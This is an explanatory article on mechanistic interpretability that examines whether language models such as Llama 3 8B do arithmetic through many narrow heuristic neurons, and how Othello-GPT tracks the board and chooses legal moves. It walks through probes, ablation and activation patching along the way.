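# Do language models do arithmetic and play board games by bags of heuristics, and does that predict where they fail?

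## What does it mean to say that a model works by a bag of heuristics?

A bag of heuristics is a mechanism that reaches its answer by adding up many narrow rules, each valid only for some inputs, with no single general procedure behind them. The phrase came into use for language models in 2024, when *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) applied it to the way several models do arithmetic, and a forum post applied it to a small model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Both works belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a network carries out, based on its internal activity. The claim is about how a model reaches its answers, not how often they are correct, so a model could get nearly every arithmetic problem right and still work this way.

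### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. It then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. How the text splits into tokens matters a good deal for arithmetic. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number up to about a thousand, so the prompt "38 + 46 =" is four tokens long and the model produces the answer 84 as one token rather than digit by digit.

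Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3 8B). Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at the "=" sign, an attention head can pick out the position of the 38 and copy something about it across. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their account of the architecture around this running total, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

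vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

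If we treat the rescaling just before the final step as fixed, the logit for "84" is a sum of contributions from individual components, such as attention heads and neurons. When people say that components "vote" for an answer, they mean that each one contributes to this sum.

### What one neuron contributes

An MLP neuron is one unit in a feed-forward layer. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, using learned weights, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. The neuron therefore detects a pattern in its input and writes its vector when the pattern appears. If it detects pairs of even numbers, and its vector lines up with the final matrix's columns for even numbers, it raises the logits of all the even answers together. A heuristic neuron is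 one that fires for a recognisable pattern of inputs and pushes the output towards answers that fit the pattern.

This idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and gave graduate students the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", another to passages that break off in the middle of a time range. Each neuron also writes a vector that promotes some tokens as the next word. Even in the upper layers, the token this vector promoted most matched the actual next word in the neuron's strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, though that is still thousands of times better than chance.

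They also found that a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the next token that the layer scored highest was not the top-scoring token for any of its neurons. This is possible because the layer adds its neurons' contributions together, so a token that no neuron scores highest can still have the highest total.

Researchers have disagreed about whether single neurons are sensible things to study. Many neurons fire on inputs that seem unrelated, and for some years much of the field preferred to train separate tools that extract cleaner units. Several results from 2026 support studying neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovers nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects using only about 200 MLP neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for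 Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write as well as what activates them, and finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a recent open model have one dominant role, but that some are mixed. A rule assigned to a neuron is therefore probably best read as a description of its main role, and may be incomplete.

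### A table, a bag of rules, a procedure

A model that answers "38 + 46 =" correctly might have memorised the answer. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and the entry for 38 + 46 does not help with 38 + 47. The extreme case is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous list. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take Blockhead to be how sceptics picture language models.

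The model might instead add 38 and 46 by a general procedure, such as the one children learn: 8 and 6 make 14, so write 4 and carry 1, then 3, 4 and 1 make 8. This procedure requires a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

A bag of heuristics sits between the two. Take the rule that two even numbers have an even sum. It holds without exception, it applies to a quarter of all pairs, and on 38 + 46 it strikes out half of the thousand candidates from 0 to 999. It also leaves 84 level with 2, 86 and 998. To get any further the model needs other rules that cut the candidates up differently. Suppose that three more apply, and that each rule gives one vote to every number that fits it:

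| Rule | 84 | 94 | 54 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum lies between 80 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The sum is a multiple of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The sum leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The rules and their equal weights are invented, but votes add up the same way in a real model. 84 wins even though no single rule picked it out. Its lead is narrow, with 36 other numbers below a thousand only one vote behind. If a vote were worth one logit, 84 would be the most probable answer but would still have less than a one in ten chance, so a bag that works well needs far more rules or larger weights.

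The toy bag also fails in characteristic ways. Suppose the rule about the range 80 to 99 fails to fire. Then 84 ties with 24, 54, 114 and every other number that differs from it by a multiple of 30, while 85, the nearest wrong answer, gets no votes. Someone who knew the rules could predict that this model would be off by multiples of 30 and hardly ever by one. A lookup table would instead fail on the sums it didn't contain. The school method would not fail if carried out correctly, but one faulty step would spoil every sum that used that step.

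The boundary between rules and procedure is less sharp than the example suggests, because one can rewrite the school method as a set of rules, beginning with "if the last digits are 8 and 6, favour answers ending in 4". A forum essay, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, defends heuristics as a good way to describe neural networks in general, but concedes that with a big enough bag, one can break down basically anything into heuristics. The claim is therefore informative only if it specifies a limited list of rules and how they combine. The essay also notes a streetlight effect, in which researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated data structures, so the evidence will lean towards simple rules whatever the truth is.

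Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single network can contain memorised fragments, shallow rules and compact general mechanisms, and that the sensible question is which of them handles a given task. The mix can change during training. In grokking, a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to get unseen ones right, typically while its internal complexity falls.

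### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers mainly use three tools to tell these mechanisms apart. The least invasive is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether, by the tenth layer, the vector at the "=" sign records that the first number is even. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand sums, stores that vector each time, fits a linear classifier to some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. High accuracy in the test shows that the information is present and easy to extract.

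An accurate probe is evidence of a correlation, as Ferrando and colleagues put it, but does not show that the model uses the information. Attention may have copied across everything about the number 38, including that it is even, without any later layer using its evenness. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, which researchers check by training a second probe on randomised labels to see how well it does. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the model, for instance by shifting the vector until the probe outputs "odd" and then checking whether the model's answer changes.

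Ablation means switching off a component, or replacing its activity by an average, to see what the model loses. The choice of replacement matters. Setting a neuron to zero can hand the later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive, and the damage may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the neuron's job. Averages are gentler. They also allow the reverse experiment, in which researchers keep a small set of components intact and replace everything else by its average activity. If the small set still does the task, it is a candidate for the circuit, the subset of components that carries the task out. The usual measure of success is faithfulness:

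faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

If the full model prefers the right answer by 5 logits, the fully averaged model by 1, and the circuit alone by 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.9. Because faithfulness is measured over a whole set of inputs, a circuit could score 0.9 and still fail on different inputs from the full model, which seriously limits the score's use for predicting errors. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for its removal.

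Activation patching copies a component's activity from a model's run on one input into its run on another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "21 + 15 =", saves the output of one MLP layer, and substitutes it for that layer's output while the model processes "38 + 46 =". If the answer moves from 84 towards 36, that layer carries something that helps to decide the sum. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that works into one that does not shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The paper also recommends measuring effects in logits, where most of them add, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a tipping point.

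The bag-of-heuristics account relies heavily on the assumption that neurons' effects add up. If switching off one neuron changes another's effect, then effects measured one at a time will not sum to the right total. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that for simple idealised connections, patching one component at a time cannot detect some interactions between components, and that this blind spot grows with the number of components. They also tested one pair of attention heads in the small model GPT-2, from a well-studied circuit that predicts which person a sentence will name next. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the effects of that pair nearly add up. They call the result exploratory, and it is not direct evidence about neurons that do arithmetic.

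According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, strong evidence for a circuit requires several results to agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A mechanism could pass all these tests on sums the model gets right without showing which sums the model gets wrong.

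### The question

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics instead of a full grasp of the task should fail on some inputs. Mathematical results support this expectation by linking general competence to an accurate world model, which is a description of the task's states and of how actions change them that can be recovered from the model's internals or behaviour. A good account of the heuristics should predict a failure set, the inputs on which the described mechanism must or may give a wrong answer, before anyone has looked at the model's mistakes. The prediction should be specific enough to separate some sums from others, or an Othello position from the one a move earlier. An account that can only explain errors after they are found is less useful, even if it describes the model's circuit faithfully.

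## Which rules do language models use to do arithmetic?

The most detailed list of arithmetic rules comes from Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025). They studied four pretrained models without training them further on arithmetic. They focused on Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =". Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to fit in one token. Division results were rounded down to a whole number, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

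Llama 3 8B gets 97% of these additions right, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. The older models do much worse. Pythia gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Nikankin and colleagues searched for the mechanism using only prompts that the model answered correctly. That is sensible for explaining how the model gets right answers, but it means they chose the circuit without using any of the model's errors.

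### From the whole model to 200 neurons a layer

They began by patching one attention head or MLP layer at a time. If the activity copied into "226 − 68 =" comes from "21 + 17 =", for instance, the question is how far the swap moves the model from 158 towards 38. They measured this with a formula from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*:

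effect = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) ÷ P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) ÷ P\*(158) ]

Here P is a probability before the swap and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.1% to 0.3% and lowers the probability of 158 from 90% to 60%. The rise contributes 2 and the fall contributes 0.5, so the effect is their average, 1.25. The formula gives a lot of weight to changes in tiny probabilities. Nikankin and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with logits, and the same components had the largest effects.

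Llama 3 8B needs only six of its 1,024 attention heads for each of addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three of these heads serve all four operators. A head in layer 16 copies the first number to the final position, which is the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. The first MLP layer adds information about each number at that number's own position. For example, one neuron fires for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at the equals sign do the rest of the computation. A linear probe can pick the answer out of a thousand possibilities only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16.

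Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found the same bottleneck by another method. They blocked every token in Llama 3 8B from receiving information about the other tokens' values until layer 15, then let the final position read from the others for only two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that it normally gets right, and 85% of the two-number ones. So the model mostly combines the numbers late in its computation, at the final position.

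The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found carries nearly all of the support for the right answer, with a faithfulness of 0.96 averaged over the four operators. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right. Faithfulness is based on a score for each prompt, the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, which is exactly 1 whenever the right answer comes first. If, for example, the score is 0.6 when all activations are replaced by their averages, a faithfulness of 0.96 corresponds to a score of 0.984. With a top logit of 20, the right answer's logit would then be about 0.3 lower, putting it in second place or below.

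They then patched one neuron at a time and found that most have almost no effect on arithmetic. For each operator, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers (roughly 1.5%) are enough for high faithfulness, which makes 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. Roughly 45% of an operator's important neurons are unique to it, so at the neuron level the model has four overlapping circuits rather than one.

### Five kinds of rule

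To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers, with one number on each axis. A neuron that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, and one that responds to the first number's remainder when divided by a fixed number produces evenly spaced stripes. The researchers settled on five kinds of rule after inspecting the plots by eye.

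| Kind of rule | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in some interval | Sums between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | Products that are multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the answer matches a three-digit template | Sums with a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions such as 74 − 74, where the neuron promotes 0 |
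| Multiple results | The answer belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

A person would not think of using some of these rules. For example, no school method of multiplication has a step that favors multiples of 13. The neuron that does this is in layer 30, and the ten numbers its output vector promotes most are all multiples of 13, including 364, 585 and 936.

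Rules also differ in how they affect the output. A direct rule depends on both operands and promotes answers that fit, as the multiples-of-13 neuron does. An indirect rule depends on one operand at a time and often produces output for later layers to use. One addition neuron in layer 16 fires when the operands are small, mostly below 100, yet the numbers it promotes most include 922 and 873, which are too large to be the sum of two such operands. Its output makes sense only as an input to other neurons. This complicates the picture of rules as independent votes, because some rules work by providing input to others.

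Plots can suggest which rules a neuron follows, but 3,200 neurons per operator are too many to sort by eye, so Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules automatically. For example, about 7,000 of the 90,601 possible pairs fit the rule "the sum is a multiple of 13". The procedure finds the roughly 7,000 pairs on which a neuron contributes most to the right answer, counting both how strongly it fires and how much its vector promotes that answer. (For indirect rules, only the firing counts.) If at least 60% of those pairs fit the rule, the neuron gets that label. A neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the top neurons got at least one, while the rest had patterns that nobody could name.

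A label for a narrow rule is much better evidence than a label for a broad one. Half of all pairs have an even sum, so a neuron that has nothing to do with evenness would still match that rule on about 50% of its top pairs, close to the 60% threshold. For multiples of 13, an unrelated neuron would match on under 8%. The threshold also allows up to 40% of a neuron's strongest inputs to break its rule. Nikankin and colleagues had no known answers to calibrate against, and chose 0.6 after estimating by hand how many wrong matches and missed matches it produced. The rules also come from a coarse grid, so a neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 is labelled "100 to 200".

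Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, ran the same matching procedure on a smaller group of neurons, the ones that matter for problems whether they are written as symbols, stories or Python code. In Llama 3 8B, the procedure labelled nearly all of the neurons for subtraction and multiplication, but only 594 of 784 for addition and 424 of 768 for division. So the 91% figure may not hold for every selection of neurons.

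For additions in plain symbols, by their counts, about 79% of the labels in Llama 3 8B concern the answer (its digits, remainder or size), and the remaining 21% concern the operands. In the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, 56% concern the answer. These counts don't measure effects on the output, so they shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, a neuron that fires when the sum ends in 4 responds to something that depends on both operands, though its label doesn't show whether the neuron combined them itself or an earlier layer did.

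### How the rules pick out 158

Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron, number 12,439 in layer 24, that fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =". It raises the logits of the 31 whole numbers in that interval. If two other rules, made up here for illustration, favored numbers that end in 8 and numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, only the correct answer, 158, would satisfy all three.

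| Rule | Numbers that fit this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 (reported) | 150, 151, 152, … 180 |
| Ends in 8 (illustration) | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 (illustration) | 158 |

When divided by 3, 168 leaves no remainder and 178 leaves remainder 1, so only 158 passes all three rules. The study found both kinds of added rule, digit patterns and remainders, but their pairing with this prompt is invented. The real model also adds up the rules' support for each candidate instead of eliminating candidates.

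A neuron can apply a range rule, such as detecting a result between 150 and 180, before the model has worked out the exact result. Each neuron in Llama 3 computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes the first through a function that maps negative values close to zero, and multiplies the two. If the residual stream records the rough size of both numbers in a subtraction, the first sum could represent their difference minus 150, and the second 180 minus their difference. The product is then close to zero for differences below 150, positive between 150 and 180, and negative above 180. Nobody has shown that neuron 12,439 works in exactly this way, but it could, without any other part of the model having worked out 158.

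Rules about remainders are harder to compute. A model can't use a pair of weighted sums of two numbers' sizes to tell whether their difference leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. It needs a representation of numbers that repeats every three steps, and other researchers have proposed that models add using repeating features like these. A remainder rule is simple to state but depends on a good deal of computation in earlier layers.

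### Taking rules away

So far, these rules only describe when neurons fire. To test whether they affect the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues took each rule, set the activation of every neuron with that label to zero, and tested 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't. Removing the neurons for "the first number is even" should lower accuracy more on prompts like 226 − 68 than on prompts like 227 − 68. For most rules, accuracy did fall more on the prompts that fit. Accuracy on those prompts fell by 29 points on average, from 95%.

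Setting activations to zero can lower accuracy simply because the resulting activations are unnatural, but this should affect both groups of prompts, so the evidence for the account is the gap between them. The paper gives two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. First, some neurons don't activate strongly on many of the prompts their rule covers, so removing them changes little there. Second, the model uses several kinds of rule for each problem. If the range neurons for 226 − 68 are removed, the neurons for the last digit and for various remainders are still there.

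In their other experiment, they listed the rules that should apply to each sum, given the two numbers and the correct answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply to the sum. Switching off the matching neurons did far more harm in both Llama models and in the two older ones.

These ablations are the study's best evidence that the labels mean something, because the labels let a researcher identify the neurons the model needs to get a given sum right. However, they only predict how a damaged model will fail. The method needs the correct answer as an input and applies to sums that the intact model gets right, so it doesn't predict which sums the intact model will get wrong. When Nikankin and colleagues compared sums the model got right with sums it got wrong, the rules' total support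 for the correct answer differed only slightly on average. The ablations also don't show whether the labelled neurons are separate rules or parts of one well-organised procedure, because a procedure that handled size, last digit and remainder in separate neurons would break in the same way.

### The rules during training

A model might start out with rules and later replace them with something better, or the other way round. Nikankin and colleagues could check this in Pythia because its developers published copies of the model from many points in its training. They examined the final version, after 143,000 training steps, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps back to step 23,000, the earliest at which they judged its arithmetic good enough to study.

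The final set of heuristic neurons builds up gradually over this period. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already have their final rules account for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' contribution. The model also has other rules at these stages, but they matter less and gradually disappear. Switching off 25 well-matched neurons in each layer brings accuracy close to zero at every stage. If another mechanism had been doing the arithmetic early on, switching off these neurons should not have reduced accuracy so much.

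Pythia's training record shows no sign of an abrupt change like grokking. But the record starts only after Pythia has learned to do some arithmetic, and Pythia is still poor at it when training ends. It may not have reached a transition that a better model would go through. No one has a comparable training record for Llama 3, which gets nearly all additions right.

### Rules for whole numbers

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their kinds of rule are ones people could recognise in a plot, and that the model may be using abstractions people don't recognise. A neuron that looks like a loose match for "150 to 180" could be an exact match for something with no short name. There is a hint of this in one of their subtraction neurons, which is labelled "multiple of 8". The ten numbers it promotes most (192, 384, 288 and so on) are all multiples of 16, which the list of remainder rules doesn't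 include because it stops at 15.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) examined the 20 most informative neurons for each digit position in ten layers of Llama 3 8B. They saw similar patterns but described them differently. They suggest that a heuristic neuron may be a rough version of a subroutine for one digit, such as the tens, within a larger digit-by-digit circuit. Their sample was small, and they call the results preliminary.

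The other limit is that every number had to be a single token. A neuron can promote "158" as a whole only if the vocabulary contains it. Models in the Qwen and Gemma families split numbers into digits, so they have to write 1, then 5, then 8, and a rule like "between 150 and 180" can't act on the output in the same way. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such models might lead to different conclusions. Some evidence suggests that these models also determine the full number before writing it. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of answers with the same first digit and swapped the part of Gemma 4 12B's internal activity that encodes the number but does not affect the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, and in 77.6% of cases the next digit changed to match the other number. They did not test whether narrow rules produce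 the full number.

### Symbols, stories and code

All the rules so far come from bare prompts like "226 − 68 =". People more often encounter arithmetic in sentences or, when programming, in code. If the model had a separate bag of heuristics for each format, we couldn't use the rules for one to predict errors in another.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan found an early hint that the way a model does arithmetic doesn't depend on how the problem is written. In one layer of GPT-J, half of the 400 most important neurons were the same for sums in digits and sums in number words, compared with about 10% expected by chance. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same calculations written as symbols, short word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, and kept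 those that ranked high in all three.

The formats shared the largest proportion of neurons among the top 50 to 100 in each layer, and the proportion shrank as lower-ranked neurons were included. So the formats share the most important neurons, while less important ones tend to be specific to one format. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the support for the right answer in addition and subtraction, once the intersected lists had somewhere between 100 and 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons eliminated much of that support, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

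They then took calculations that the 8B model gets right in one format and wrong in another. They ran the model on the format it gets right, recorded the activity of the shared neurons at the last token, and copied that activity into the run on the format it gets wrong.

| Operation | Share of failed symbolic prompts that the copying repaired |
|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% |
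| Division | About 90% from word problems, less consistent from code |

The figures for addition and subtraction needed only about 50 neurons per layer. Copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit. The result supports this, but it is weaker evidence about causes than the 97% might suggest. These neurons write the answer, so activity copied from a run that was about to produce 158 already favours 158, and it isn't surprising that the repaired run produces 158 too. The experiment does show that the rest of the model processes these neurons' output in the same way whatever the format. It doesn't explain why the neurons were in the wrong state, and the study didn't alter attention or the earlier layers.

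Many errors probably start there. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced short word problems through Llama 3 8B. The model works out which operation the story needs at around layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and calculates from about layer 18. When they replaced the activity for an addition story with activity from a subtraction problem, the answer to a question about 5 and 3 changed from 8 to 2. The model subtracted correctly, but the story called for addition. How the numbers reach the calculation also depends on the problem's format. The stripped-down pathway that Mamidanna and colleagues found keeps 85% of the model's correct answers on bare additions and all of them on "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% on a story about cookies and 0.1% on Python code.

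Wording can therefore cause errors in different ways, each of which should produce a different kind of wrong answer. If the model picks the wrong operation, the answer will be correct for another problem, as 2 is for 5 − 3. If the rules receive a garbled number, the answer should fit a nearby sum. If the rules receive the right information but fire weakly, the answer should share many properties with the right one, such as 168 in place of 158. A list of arithmetic rules could help to predict only the last kind of error. Cheng and colleagues found that models answering in one step, without written working, were better at setting up the right expression than at calculating it, so faulty calculation may be the more common problem.

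The neurons' labels can also change between formats. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same set of rule families for symbols, stories and code. That is far above chance, and the sets overlap a good deal even when they differ. Some of the disagreement may come from the 60% cut-off, since a neuron that scores 61% in one format and 59% in another gains or loses a label without changing much. Still, a list of a neuron's rules based on bare sums would often be slightly wrong for word problems.

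Some tasks that don't look like sums also use the same mechanism. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as it would in an ordinary sum, then converting 14 to February. Text and image problems seem to share less. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, including two-number arithmetic, and found that the two circuits shared only 18% of their components on average, though the parts that produce the answer were interchangeable. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma 4 represents sums in text and in images with the same geometry but along different directions in the residual stream.

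The main consequence for predicting errors is that predictions must specify the prompt, not just the two numbers. Naganna and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 2,520 multiplications in each prompt format. It got 96.9% right as Python code, 75.4% as bare symbols and 65.3% as word problems, so it got at least 543 of the products right in code but wrong in symbols. Most of the important neurons are the same in both formats, and so is the list of rules that apply to a problem such as 12 × 17. Predicting which format will produce an error would also require knowing how strongly each rule fires with that particular wording.

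## How does a model trained on Othello moves track the board and choose legal moves?

A list of Othello moves shows only where the players put their discs, but the legality of the next move depends on the discs' current colours, which change during play. Unlike a model doing addition, whose prompt contains both numbers it needs, a model predicting legal moves has to work out the colours and then apply the rules. Researchers can explain fairly well how one small model applies the rules, but their account of how it works out the colours is patchy.

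### The game and the model

Two people play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Research on this model usually labels rows with letters and columns with numbers, so B4 is directly below A4. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more enemy discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips every enemy disc trapped between them. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

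Suppose Black opens on C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White has one disc left, on E4, and three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. C6 is legal because the diagonal from C6 runs through the black disc on D5 to White's disc on E4. A board pattern is a line of discs like this one that makes a move on a particular square legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty, and its training data contains no description of the board, colours or rules. Since the moves are random, the best possible prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves, so the model learns which moves are legal but no strategy.

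The model's top choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the games that open on C5, a quarter of all possible games. That version still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time, which it can't have done by memorising whole games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a stricter measure, the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, and found that this error grows during the game to about 7% near the end.

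### A record of the board

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by training probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the residual stream. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on Othello-GPT, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the state of the board in a nonlinear form.

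Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels were the problem. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

| Labels | Type of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
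| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let *b* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* × *b* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add up weighted features, so it can't compute this product even if the residual stream contains both *m* and *b*. The "mine" and "yours" labels also suit the task better, because legal moves depend on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent, not on their colors.

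A probe might score well without any record of captures, because most of the board can be predicted from simpler facts. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested a classifier that used which player had placed a disc on each square, and when, but ignored captures. It got about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5% in the same test, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the simple classifier and a perfect score. The model must therefore have computed most of the captures by the time the probe reads its activity.

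The model's record of the board also has some structure. Linear probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of square and label. The probe in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) builds all of these from one set of vectors for squares and another for labels, and it reached 99% accuracy with 58% of the parameters. So "D5 is mine" and "D5 is yours" share a component for D5, and "D5 is mine" and "C4 is mine" share a component for "mine". The model seems to have only one such record. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed a linear probe's directions from the activity after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on the rest. Accuracy fell to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels.

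### Editing the record

None of this proves that the model uses its record of the board to choose moves. Researchers test that by changing the record without changing the list of moves.

After Black opens on C5, White is to move, and the black disc on D5 counts as "yours". An experimenter adds the vector for "D5 is mine" to the model's residual stream at each layer, so that a probe reads D5 as White's. With this change, C6 is no longer legal, because D5 is no longer an enemy disc to capture. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, because each is at the end of a line that runs through a black disc to D5. C4 and E6 stay legal. If the model chooses moves from its internal record of the board, it should drop C6 and add the three new squares, although the opening move in its prompt hasn't changed.

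When researchers edit the board encoded in Othello-GPT's internal activity, the model reliably predicts moves that are legal on the altered board. The usual test changes one square in each of 1,000 positions and compares the model's highest-scoring squares with the legal ones. If five squares are legal, the errors are the illegal squares among the model's top five plus the legal squares missing from them. Li and colleagues edited the activity with a nonlinear probe and cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues cut it to 0.10 simply by adding a vector, and to 0.02 when they erased a disc instead of changing its colour. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once and still found almost no errors.

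Li and colleagues also ran the test on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, and the average error was even lower, at 0.06. A collection of narrow rules could also pass this test if each rule reads only one line of squares, because an impossible board can consist entirely of familiar lines. The result therefore doesn't prove that the model has a general grasp of the rules of Othello.

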